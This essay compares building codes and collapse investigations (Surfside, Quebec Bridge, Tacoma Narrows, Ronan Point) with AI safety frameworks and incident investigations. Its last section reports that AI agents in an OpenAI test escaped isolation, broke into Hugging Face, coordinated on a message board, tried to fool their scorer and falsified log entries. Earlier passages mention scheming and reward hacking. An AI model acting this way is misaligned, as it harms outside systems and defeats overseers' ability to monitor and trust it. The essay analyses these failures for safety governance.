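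Anthropic had a serious reason. If the most cautious company stops and the others don't, the less cautious ones set the pace, and the world may be no safer. A binding code solves this problem. Suppose a builder in Florida fits metal straps to hold down a roof and a competitor saves money by leaving them out. If buyers can't see the straps, the careful builder loses business. Once the code requires straps on every house, the careful builder no longer loses business by fitting them. Under a voluntary pledge to pause, only the company that keeps the pledge loses business.

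American house builders have a lot of influence over their codes, but public officials have the final vote. If a rival starts building faster, a builder still can't suspend the rule on roof straps. By contrast, each of the twelve AI companies' safety frameworks in METR's survey includes a procedure for the company to update it.

A company that learns its tests were useless should update its framework to replace them. Stelling and colleagues object that outsiders often can't tell such a correction from a weakening, because many companies don't log or explain their changes. SB 53 partly fixes this by requiring a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not stop a developer from weakening a rule, but it lets the public learn that the rule has become weaker and why.

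### Arguing that a system is safe

Regulators who can't write a detailed rule can instead make the builder responsible for showing that a system is safe enough, by asking for a safety case. Britain introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and now also requires them for tall residential buildings. The method suits new technology because nobody has to know in advance what a normal design looks like. The people who know the system best make the argument for its safety, and someone else looks for flaws in it.

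A safety case has a claim, an argument and evidence. A very short one for an imaginary chatbot might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Offered through our website, the model will not give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. |
| Argument | A novice cannot make the weapon without completing one especially difficult laboratory step. If the model does not help with that step, it does not meaningfully help with the whole. |
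| Evidence | In a trial on practice versions of the step, novices who used the model did no better than novices who used a search engine. |

A reviewer could accept the trial results and still reject the case. The practice tasks might be harder than the real step, or the model might have performed below its ability because it recognised a test. The novices might have learned to use the model better with another month of practice. Writing down the argument lets reviewers see where the developer's assumptions are weak, which a test score alone doesn't show. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument to connect the two.

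The example depends on the model being unable to help with the difficult step. If a later model can help, the developer needs a different argument, for example that its filters will block the request. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have included safety cases in their frameworks.

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but not much of the method. They object mainly that frontier AI researchers have mostly written cases about whether a finished model is safe to release, whereas engineers in aviation or nuclear power start the safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not simply because the test flights didn't crash.

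They also find the analysis of hazards inconsistent. One influential paper counts only catastrophes, which it defines by billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. But a model that pursues the wrong goal is dangerous before it does that much harm, and it isn't clear when a developer using that definition should start treating the model as a hazard. In a conventional safety case, engineers would list the hazard early, try to remove it, reduce what they couldn't remove, and name a person to accept the remaining risk. British regulators expect them to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

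The criticism about timing is convincing, but the comparison with aircraft engines is imperfect. Engineers know how the shape of a turbine blade affects its strength, whereas AI developers can record every training decision and still not know which ones made the model safe, or whether any did. A safety case that covers a model's whole life would therefore be better evidence that the developer took care than that the model is safe.

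In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run could continue. This would move the safety argument into development, as Feakins and colleagues want, and would cover the period in which the agents escaped from their tests. But halfway through training, a developer can't say much about what the finished model will do, so the case would have to rest mainly on containment, which covers how well the developer has isolated the model and how quickly staff would notice an escape. Reviewers would also have to work fast to avoid a backlog like the one at England's Building Safety Regulator.

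Haste can weaken the review of a safety case as well as its writing. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but may no longer be, now that AI can produce one that looks coherent. The paper proposes that the person who approves a model should also have to show, through tests, that they can explain the case, challenge it and predict what would change it. It includes tests designed for a fictional robot maker that wanted to use an AI coding agent, but they were not tried on anyone.

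An engineer who buys steel gets a certificate of its strength and can use that figure in the design. Barrett and colleagues found that customers of frontier developers, such as their robot maker, would benefit from a safety case for the model, which they could include in their own safety cases, but that developers don't currently supply them. A certificate only helps if the supplier is honest, as the tests behind Grenfell's cladding showed.

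### Would a code written now freeze ignorance?

The main objection to writing firmer rules is that they would turn today's guesses into law. Anthropic, for example, dropped its 6× buffer in 2024. If a legislature had copied that buffer, developers might still be working to meet it. Building codes also change slowly, as the staircase proposal showed, and AI developers release several generations of models in the time one revision takes.

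A mistaken rule can do harm as well as waste money. Suppose a code had required developers to make models safe by training them on people's ratings of their answers, a standard technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The technique makes models refuse harmful requests more often, but it can also make them flatter their users, and people still find ways around it. Under such a code, a developer with a better method would have needed an exemption to use it.

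Even laws that avoid prescribing technical methods contain some numbers that will become outdated. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If developers learn to get the same abilities from fewer calculations, dangerous models will fall below that threshold. The legislature expected this and told a state agency to recommend updates every year.

The objection is strongest against prescriptive rules about the model itself. It is much weaker against a rule that a developer must publish its test methods, since that rule stays useful when the methods change. An equivalence clause like the one in American building codes would also help, because it would let an AI regulator accept a safeguard the code doesn't list, although the regulator would need staff who could judge the evidence. The AI Office can call on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC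 begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

Waiting to write a code also carries a risk, because each company still acts on its guesses in the meantime and can change them privately and under pressure from competitors. Even a crude shared rule, like the early factors of safety, would give outsiders a standard to check companies against.

### What a code could require today

The SaferAI scores help to show where a code could start. Companies have already published fairly complete provisions on governance, and the best of these combined score 75%. The best provisions on risk analysis combined score only 39%, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well. Stelling and colleagues likewise suggest that the gap exists because companies can take governance from older industries, while the methods for analysing risk are still under development.

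| | What a code could require now | What it would leave to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Named people who own, monitor and check each risk, and tests at set stages | Whether the tests capture the real danger |
| Documentation | Published methods and results, and a dated reason for every change to the framework | Whether the argument is convincing |
| Security | Limits on who can copy a model's weights, records of access, and isolated networks for dangerous tests | How capable an attacker to plan for |
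| Stop conditions | A result, written down in advance, that halts training or release, and a named person who can order the halt | Where to set that result |

Most of this is familiar to developers. In METR's survey, eleven of the twelve frameworks covered the security of model weights, and nine set conditions for halting a release. A code would mainly extend these practices to the companies that lack them and stop the others from withdrawing them. That could matter a good deal for the halting conditions, because a company is most tempted to reinterpret them when it has a finished model and a competitor is about to release one.

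A code could not yet contain a tested method for producing a well-behaved model. A concrete specification gives the ingredients and the curing time, and an engineer who follows it can expect a strength within a known range. The nearest equivalent in AI is deliberative alignment, a training technique in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules before it acts. Feakins and colleagues cite tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which the technique cut the rate of scheming, meaning the pursuit of hidden aims, from over 10% to under 1%. A code could require developers to report such results, but it could not treat the technique as proof of safety, because the next model might behave differently, or might behave well only when it detects that it is being tested.

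Insurance records support Florida's code, but there is little evidence so far that even the codifiable parts of AI development prevent harm. The European Commission is asking about agents that escaped at two companies, even though both had signed the European Code and had the two highest-scoring frameworks. These companies may have run more ambitious tests or disclosed more than others, and Virkkunen said that other companies had had incidents too.

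## What do engineers learn from collapses?

Several of the rules described so far were responses to disasters. New York required a second way out of blocks of flats after the fire of 1860, and Congress ordered bridge inspections after the Silver Bridge collapsed. Such a rule only helps if it addresses the real cause, which can be hard to find because a collapse destroys much of the evidence. When part of a block of flats in Florida collapsed in 2021, federal investigators needed five years to explain why.

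### Champlain Towers South

Champlain Towers South was a 1981 beachfront tower in Surfside, a few miles north of Miami, with 136 flats above an underground garage. Shortly after 1 a.m. on 24 June 2021, without any storm or explosion, the concrete deck around its swimming pool fell into the garage. A few minutes later the middle and east parts of the tower collapsed, killing 98 people.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the National Bureau of Standards, started an investigation within days. It published its technical findings in June 2026 (NIST, 2026), with a full report and recommendations to follow.

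The investigators first worked with rescuers to preserve evidence in the debris without hindering the search for survivors (NIST, 2026). They kept hundreds of pieces and used them to compare the building with its drawings. The upper layer of steel in the pool deck generally lay about 2 inches (50 mm) below the surface, although the drawings showed three-quarters of an inch (19 mm). Near the columns, the builders had spaced the bars about 20–40% farther apart than the engineer specified.

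Those departures, lower bars and wider spacing, would together remove very roughly a third of the bending strength over the columns in a slab 10 inches thick. A slab sags on either side of a column, which stretches its top face over the column, and the upper steel resists the stretching. The steel resists bending better the further it is from the bottom face. Lowering the bars by an inch and a quarter would reduce the bending strength by about 14%, and spacing them 20–40% further apart removes 17–29% of the steel.

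The original design was also at fault. A structural design firm hired by NIST checked it against the codes of its day and found that in some places it had less than half the required strength. The steel beam in the earlier example had an average strength about 1.6 times its average load, so with half that strength it could not have carried its average load. The pool deck probably stood for forty years because it never held the crowd that a code requires designers to allow for.

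The team then worked out what the deck had been carrying. The drawings did not show its large planters, which held palm trees for much of the building's life. In 1996 and 1997 the condominium association had the leaking deck repaired. The contractors laid a waterproof membrane, sand and new paving, which added weight to a structure that was already too weak.

The investigators examined two dozen possible explanations for how the collapse began. One was that construction of an 18-storey tower next door had damaged the building. Its builders had vibrated steel sheets into the ground about 9 feet (under 3 metres) from the basement wall. The team obtained instrument readings taken during that work, tested how the ground absorbed vibration, and modelled how much had reached the deck. People in the building had felt the work, but the vibrations were too weak at the critical connections to do damage.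 The team also ruled out sinkholes, hurricanes and the roof repairs under way in 2021.

Evidence from witnesses helped narrow down the remaining explanations. A planter wall that showed no damage in one photograph had a long crack in another taken fourteen months later, three weeks before the collapse. Around the same time, a nearby gate jammed because one side had dropped by less than half an inch. Two weeks later the drop was about an inch, and water was pouring down one column in the garage. These observations pointed to the connections between the slab and two columns. The team had already calculated an especially low safety margin for one of those connections.

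In punching shear, a flat slab breaks in a ring around a column, so that the column seems to punch through it. As the slab bends, diagonal cracks open around the column, and once a crack is wide enough, the connection between slab and column loses most of its strength. The team calculated how far the slab would have bent under its real load and compared this with the bending at which the connection would fail. To find that limit, a university laboratory built eight full-size copies of the connection, using stone from the area believed to have supplied the original concrete, and loaded them until they broke. The researchers corroded the steel in some copies with salt water and an electric current to see how much rust would weaken them.

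Investigators try to separate the trigger of a collapse from the reasons the structure was vulnerable. At Champlain Towers there was hardly any trigger. Most of the weakness dated from the design and construction, and corrosion most likely used up the remaining safety margin. One connection failed about three weeks before the collapse and another about a week before. The surrounding slab held them up until the neighbouring connections failed too.

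The disaster would have been much smaller if only the deck had fallen, but as the deck broke away, it damaged the joints at the foot of two of the tower's columns. In the laboratory, the team loaded a copy of one of these joints with 650,000 pounds (about 295 tonnes), to match the load that night, and then broke off the attached piece of deck. The joint lost its strength and the column began to drop.

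The investigators recovered few pieces of steel from the most critical connections, so they had to infer the corrosion there partly from nearby samples. They also can't establish the exact order in which the later connections failed. NIST therefore calls its account the most likely one.

After the Surfside condo collapse, Florida's legislators introduced new inspection rules for buildings of three or more storeys. Owners must have these buildings inspected when they are 30 years old, or 25 near the coast, and every ten years after that (FOX 13 News, *Surfside condo collapse*). A 2022 law also required condominium associations to save for major repairs, though legislators later gave them more flexibility because some residents faced high fees (AP, 2026).

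NIST's findings suggest that these rules address the corrosion better than the larger cause. An inspector who looks for rust and cracks can find deterioration, but a slab with half the strength it needs may look sound. Someone would have to redo the original calculations to find the problem.

### Why investigators leave blame to the courts

NIST's team had to find the technical cause and recommend improvements to codes and practice. A Florida court handled compensation separately, approving a settlement of about $1.02 billion in 2022. Congress created NIST's investigation teams in 2002, after the collapse of the World Trade Center, and US law bars the use of their reports as evidence in suits for damages.

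One reason for this separation is that witnesses have less to fear from talking to an investigator whose report can't be used in court, although lawyers can still question them. A lawsuit also needs a defendant, and the companies that designed and built Champlain Towers South no longer operate. Investigators can still describe what those companies got wrong. A settlement can also end a lawsuit before anyone has established the cause of a collapse. In this case, the settlement came four years earlier.

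Blame also gets in the way of learning, as Ren and colleagues argue, because it leaves the conditions that led to the mistake unchanged. But investigators who avoid blame may still not find those conditions. NIST showed that the design fell far below the code and that the builders departed from the design, but no records remain of whether the design engineer approved the changes or whether inspectors saw them. The findings therefore explain why the deck was weak, but not why so many people let it be built that way, which may be impossible to establish after forty years.

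### The Quebec Bridge, 1907

The railway bridge over the St Lawrence River near Quebec was to have a main span of 1,800 feet (549 metres), the longest of any cantilever bridge. In a cantilever bridge, an arm reaches out from each side and the two arms hold up a shorter span between them. On 29 August 1907 the unfinished bridge collapsed with 86 men on it, and only 11 survived (Henry Petroski, American Scientist, 2004).

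The lower parts of a cantilever arm are in compression. A long strut in compression can buckle, which means it bows sideways and the load then bends it further. At Quebec, struts near the pier buckled under a bridge heavier than its designers had calculated. They had estimated the dead load, the weight of the bridge itself, early on and had not updated the figure, which was about 18% too low, according to STRUCTURE magazine. The true weight was therefore about 1.22 times the calculated weight. An error that large would use up all of the modern American load factor of 1.2 on dead load. The designers had also permitted unusually high stresses, so the bridge had less strength to spare.

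Warning signs appeared more than two months before the bridge fell. Parts of it were visibly bending, and the bending grew. Labourers raised concerns, which the project team ignored. Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer with the final say, never visited the site during construction. Peter Szlapka, who led the design, did visit but had no field experience to help him interpret what he saw. On the final day, Cooper telegraphed the bridge company's office in Pennsylvania to add no more load, but nobody stopped the work in Quebec, and the bridge collapsed that afternoon.

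Engineers gave the replacement bridge much heavier members. For the longest spans, the profession turned from cantilevers to suspension bridges, which hang the roadway from cables. This avoided the problem of enormous struts but did not address how engineers had treated the warnings.

### Tacoma Narrows, 1940

Wind wrecked several suspension bridges in the early nineteenth century, so John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, stiffened his decks with trusses and added diagonal cables to limit movement. His bridges held up so well that later engineers came to think these parts were unnecessary and gradually left them out.

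Leon Moisseiff designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State to have a light, slender deck. Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle* reports that the bridge's length was 72 times its width, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge in New York. The deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot of length, compared with 31,000 for the New York bridge. In November 1940, four months after it opened, the bridge broke apart in a wind of 42 miles per hour (68 km/h).

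The investigators concluded that the bridge met the accepted practice of its day, which treated wind as a steady sideways push. But when a light deck twists a little, the wind strikes it at a new angle and can twist it further. If the wind adds more energy in each swing than the structure absorbs, the swings grow. For illustration, if each swing were 5% larger than the last, they would double in size after about 14 swings.

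The deck needed more stiffness or a different shape. A bigger safety factor on the wind's sideways push would not have prevented the collapse. Engineers rebuilt the bridge with stiffening trusses and began serious research into how wind moves long, slender structures, including tests of model decks in wind tunnels.

Engineers had warnings here too. Other suspension bridges of the period moved unexpectedly in the wind. The undulations were small on the Golden Gate Bridge but potentially destructive on the Thousand Islands Bridge. Engineers had fitted extra cables to some of these bridges but disagreed about where the cables should go, because nobody fully understood the motion.

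### Ronan Point, 1968

Ronan Point, a 22-storey block of flats in east London, was assembled from factory-made concrete walls and floors, with no beams or columns. In May 1968, about two months after the first tenants moved in, gas exploded in a flat near a corner of the 18th storey. Engineer-it's *Structural design failures* describes how the blast blew out the walls, which left the panels above without support. Those panels fell and brought down the corner below, and four people died.

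The woman whose cooker set off the explosion at Ronan Point survived, which suggests the explosion was small. A gas leak in one kitchen should not bring down every flat in the corner of a tower, but this one did because the panels had no second path for their load once one wall was lost.

In 1970 the British government introduced rules for buildings of five or more storeys to prevent disproportionate collapse, in which the damage is out of proportion to its cause. A designer could show that removing any one supporting part would bring down no more than 15% of a storey or 70 square metres, whichever was less. A part that failed this check had to withstand a pressure of 34 kilonewtons per square metre, or about 35 tonnes on a wall of 10 square metres. The removal check led to the one in which a designer deletes a column from the structural model.

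Such a rule protects only the buildings it applies to. Champlain Towers South opened thirteen years after the Ronan Point collapse, and NIST found that its middle and east parts were vulnerable to progressive collapse, in which one failure sets off the next. The west part survived partly because the floors met a concrete wall there that was strong enough to stop the collapse from spreading. Beyond the end of that wall, the floor slabs happened to tear before they could pull down the next columns.

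### Does a great bridge fall every thirty years?

In a 1977 paper, the British engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker examined 143 structural accidents. They noticed a pattern in the accidents involving large metal bridges, and Petroski later developed the idea.

| Collapse | Years since the previous one | What the design method neglected |
|---|---|---|
| Dee Bridge, England, 1847 | | Long cast-iron beams can twist and buckle sideways |
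| Tay Bridge, Scotland, 1879 | 32 | The full force of a storm |
| Quebec Bridge, Canada, 1907 | 28 | Buckling of very large struts |
| Tacoma Narrows Bridge, United States, 1940 | 33 | Swings that grow in the wind |
| Milford Haven Bridge, Wales, and West Gate Bridge, Australia, 1970 | 30 | Buckling of thin steel plates with slight flaws and stresses left by welding |

In Sibly and Walker's explanation, the first bridges of a new type are small, so some effect, such as wind on the deck, hardly matters. After these bridges succeed, designers build longer and lighter versions and forget the limits within which their method worked. Eventually the neglected effect causes a bridge to fail, through what they call "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". Sibly and Walker suggest that thirty years may be long enough for a communication gap to open between one generation of engineers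 and the next.

Geometry supports the part of the explanation about size. If a builder doubles every dimension of a structure, its weight grows eightfold but the cross-section of each part grows only fourfold, so the stress from its own weight doubles. AISC (2006), the American steel construction institute, cites Galileo's stories of large ships and obelisks that broke up although their builders had carefully scaled them up from smaller ones that worked.

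The Dee Bridge shows how the success of similar designs can mislead. It collapsed in 1847, a year after a government inspector passed it. He disliked the way its iron beams were reinforced, but he virtually admitted that he approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to be standing up well.

The thirty-year interval has much weaker support. The four gaps look remarkably even, and if the three middle dates had fallen at random between 1847 and 1970, the chance of all four lying between 28 and 33 years would be only about 1 in 4,000. But that calculation assumes that someone chose the five cases before knowing their dates. Spread over the same period, 143 accidents would average more than one a year, enough for anyone to find a thirty-year series. Sibly and Walker did select by type of failure, which counts in their favour, and they offered the timing only as a point for discussion.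 Still, the series leaves out the Silver Bridge in 1967 and the second Quebec Bridge, whose central span fell into the river in 1916 and killed 13 people.

Petroski's 1993 prediction is a fairer test of the pattern. He projected it forward to about 2000 and picked the cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run from a tower to the deck, as the type most likely to fail. The Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* summarised the forecast as a catastrophic failure of a major cable-stayed bridge somewhere in the world. Spans were growing and cables were vibrating in ways nobody had expected, much as suspension bridges had moved before the Tacoma Narrows collapse. But engineers fitted dampers to the cables, and no such bridge collapsed.

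Petroski then proposed two footbridges instead, one opened in Paris in 1999 and London's Millennium Bridge, opened in 2000. Both swayed sideways as people crossed them. Walkers push slightly to each side as they step, and when the deck began to move they fell into step with it to keep their balance, which made it move more. This fits the explanation well, since designers had been able to ignore the sideways push on earlier footbridges. But neither bridge collapsed, and the London one reopened after a refit, so Petroski had changed what counted as a failure as well as the type of bridge.

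He was also flexible about dates. When a motorway bridge collapsed in Minneapolis in 2007, he told Discover that 2007 "might still be in the range". He later left it out because it resulted from undersized connecting plates, not a new type of behaviour. A range of seven years on either side of each due date covers 15 years in every 30, so a collapse in a random year would have an even chance of fitting the pattern. By this pattern, the next collapse is due around 2030.

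Most bridge failures are unrelated to this pattern. Equipment World's *ASCE offers study on causes of bridge failures between 1989 and 2000* describes an analysis of more than 500 American cases. Floods and scour, the washing away of soil around foundations, accounted for almost 53% of them, and collisions and overloading for another 20%. Sibly and Walker's explanation is about a small number of ambitious designs. It gives their designers a useful question to ask, which is what they could safely ignore in the earlier, smaller versions. Even for these designs, the explanation comes from studying failures, whereas the engineers of cable-stayed bridges, which kept getting longer after 1993, noticed the warning signs and dealt with them.

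### Can anyone spot an accident-prone project?

In *The Prediction of Proneness to Structural Accidents* (1973), the British engineer Sir Alfred Pugsley drew on past failures to make a short list of risk factors in a project that engineers could judge before construction. Some concern novelty, such as new materials, new building methods or an unfamiliar type of structure. Others concern the experience and organisation of the team and the research behind the design. The rest are industrial, financial or political pressures from outside. Several engineers could assess the same project and compare their answers.

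The Quebec Bridge would have scored badly on such a list because it had a record span, an absent chief engineer and a designer who had never worked on site. But it is easier to give a bridge a bad score when we already know that its collapse killed 75 people. D. I. Blockley, commenting on Pugsley's paper, accepted that the method relies on subjective judgement and thought that only very experienced engineers should use it.

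Blockley took the idea further in *Analysis of Structural Failures* (1977), which scored 23 major accidents and one existing structure, and ranked the accidents by how inevitable they had been. Human error was again the main cause. The scores show that the factors are present in accidents, but showing that they predict accidents would have required a comparison with many successful projects, plenty of which also have tight budgets and inexperienced staff.

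Even a good checklist would raise many false alarms. Suppose that 10 projects in every 10,000 end in a serious accident, and that the checklist flags 9 of those 10 but also a tenth of the sound projects. It would flag 1,008 projects, of which 999 would be sound. A flag would hardly justify cancelling a bridge, but the flagged projects would be about nine times as likely as the average project to end in a serious accident, which is a good reason to send the best reviewers to them first.

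### Mistakes that hurt nobody

Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are more common than collapses, and engineers can learn from them without the serious harm. *Learning from 15 Failures* (2000) called for a databank of accidents and near misses, so that engineers could see how often each type occurred and why. Britain has had a confidential reporting scheme for structural safety, CROSS, since 2005. Engineers who notice a mistake or a dangerous practice can report it to CROSS, which does not investigate or punish. Its staff remove details that would identify the people and the project, experts add comments, and CROSS publishes the result for anyone to read.

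Such a warning can put a danger on record without obliging anyone to act, as happened with a school roof in Kent. The roof was made of reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete, a lightweight material full of bubbles that British builders used widely from the 1950s. It collapsed on a weekend in 2018, when the school was empty. In 2019 the safety committee that worked alongside CROSS published an alert that told owners to check roofs of this kind. Only in August 2023, after further failures and days before the start of term, did the government tell more than 100 schools in England to close the affected parts of their buildings.

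Confidential reporting also has drawbacks. With the names removed, an outsider can't check a report or look for the same mistake in the designer's other buildings. And since reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't show how common a mistake is.

That limits what anyone can conclude from Andrew Lawrence's claim that design errors are increasing. Lawrence, an engineer at the design firm Arup, believes this on the evidence of confidential reports and legal claims, although he credits twentieth-century codes with practically eliminating building collapses in most developed countries (*As structural engineers, safety must be our highest priority*, 2023).

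He offers plausible reasons. Software lets engineers go straight to a detailed model that is almost impossible to check, without first working through a simple one. Most codes date from when timber buildings were smaller and simpler than those now going up. More engineers are extending old buildings, which takes different skills from designing new ones. For example, adding two storeys to an eight-storey block increases its weight by about 25%, but increases the overturning effect of a uniform wind by 56%, because that effect grows with the square of the height.

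Lawrence also explains why engineers might not notice they were getting worse. A roof that would fail under a snowfall expected once in fifty years has an 82% chance of surviving its first ten. An engineer could therefore repeat the same error in every building for years and still have an impressive record. When firms discover mistakes, they usually keep them quiet to protect their reputation or legal position.

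But Lawrence gives no figures, and more reports might only mean that engineers have become more willing to report. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* describes a similar problem with an American database of bridge failures, in which New York had a strikingly high number. New York ran the database, so it probably recorded its own failures more diligently. Engineers could test Lawrence's claim by rechecking a random sample of finished designs every year, as NIST's contractor did for one building, and counting all the errors, reported or not.

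## How are AI failures investigated?

The closest AI counterpart to the Champlain Towers inquiry is the investigation of a break-in in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got into the computer systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. An agent is a model that can use tools and work through a long task without a person directing each step. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the agents' full ability. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet, but they found ways around both restrictions, and about 700 joined the attack.

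### Who disclosed what, and when

Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run, and on 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Willison's favourite detail, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), is that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already done so in response to the break-in. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

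Hugging Face published its own technical account in late July. OpenAI gave a short presentation at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and published a technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, published a joint investigation the same day. Both posted it on their own websites, so it is easy to mistake for two independent reports.

### Six days inside OpenAI

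*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use.

They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI in advance. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The terms left out how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. A structural engineer working on similar terms could have described how the pool deck at Champlain Towers fell, but could not have judged the inspections or the repair plan.

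The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, each recording an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. At first they had only about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they could learn little about agents that stayed out of it. After they pointed out this gap, OpenAI invited them back and supplied transcripts from the agents that a simple search could link to an improvised message board, where about 1,200 agents had been sharing ideas. To check how complete the new set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board, though with a sample of 100 that estimate could be off by several percentage points.

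The three investigators could not read all this in six days, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read much of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. It made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

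OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also acknowledge that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

### Why did the agents do it?

The two reports of 26 August differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents that tried to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks, an explanation Fortune (2026) had also reported in July. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents were already confident their task had no solution, and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The two explanations suggest different remedies, because restricting access to the solutions would address the motive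 OpenAI describes but would do little about an agent that wants to deceive the scorer.

OpenAI could examine the models' training, which gave it evidence that the outsiders lacked. It found cases in which a model had cheated and been rewarded for the result, which made it more likely to cheat again. In one training run behind the main model, attempts to probe off-limits parts of the system became more common as training went on. OpenAI also found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

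That is strong evidence that hopeless tasks trigger the behaviour. The evidence about training is weaker, because two things can rise together during a training run without one causing the other. Training a second model without the flawed rewards and checking whether it behaved better would be a stronger test, but it could be very expensive with a large model.

### The warnings before the break-in

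OpenAI's report is most useful on the warnings its staff missed. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages, and by 26 May they had used the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged odd network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

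The store crashed on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet within about a day.

At the Quebec Bridge in 1907, too, people on site saw the trouble weeks ahead and work continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) both focus on these missed warnings. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the messages, and it left how it handles such warnings more broadly to a separate review. The joint investigation did not cover those decisions either. Until OpenAI publishes more, outsiders know that the advice of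 27 June was a mistake but not why it made sense at the time. Ren and colleagues complain of the same gap in construction.

### Compared with a collapsed building

| | Champlain Towers South | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Investigators and rescuers saved hundreds of pieces of debris | OpenAI saved logs, transcripts and model weights |
| Choice of investigators | A federal agency, under a 2002 law | OpenAI invited them and agreed the questions |
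| Power to compel | Subpoenas and entry to the site | None |
| Publication | NIST publishes its own findings | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Next step | Recommendations to the bodies that write codes | OpenAI's own plan of action |
| Time to main findings | Five years | Six weeks |

The investigators had no power to compel OpenAI to cooperate, but this did less harm than it might have because OpenAI cooperated more than it had promised. Still, they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and their questions were about the attack on Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI confirmed that in June its agents had also breached a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency. OpenAI had learned of the breach in August. Australia's prime minister complained that the company did not tell his government until 10 September, in a message to a general email inbox, according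 to Johnson (2026), *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*.

The logs were also less reliable evidence than the concrete from a collapsed building. To fool the scorer, some agents learned to make a log show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found such entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All were small, obvious tests, but the investigators can't rule out subtler ones. Containing a failure can also destroy evidence. OpenAI had to wipe and rebuild machines that the agents had taken over, much as rescuers at Surfside had to move debris to reach survivors.

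The two cases differ most in the last step. NIST can't change building codes itself, but its recommendations go to committees and governments that can. No such body exists for AI companies' test environments. OpenAI says the lessons in its report apply to the whole industry, but other developers are free to ignore them.

### A failure that investigators can run again

AI investigators have some advantages over structural engineers. OpenAI could list events to the minute, while NIST can't establish the full sequence of the Champlain Towers collapse. OpenAI also knew how many agents had not joined the attack, whereas engineers seldom know how many similar buildings are still sound. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

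Developers can also repeat a test with one thing changed, whereas engineers can't rebuild a tower to try a different pool deck. After the incident, OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model breaks into systems it should leave alone, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary customers get.

Rerunning the models can recreate the conditions of the incident but not the incident itself, because a model's output is partly random, the agents influenced one another, and Hugging Face has since repaired the weaknesses they used. Nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the main model, because OpenAI had encrypted it and restricted access. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was sensible containment, but it meant that the outside investigators had to work from records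 even though the model still existed.

Chains of thought look like an even bigger advantage for AI investigators, since engineers have no comparable record of why a beam broke. Agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, often to help the other agents. But a model's written reasoning can leave out what actually changed its behaviour. One OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents cooperated because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in other settings. Both explanations could be true, or the wish to help could just be how the agents expressed the effect of that training. The terms of the joint investigation did not allow investigators to determine which was the case.

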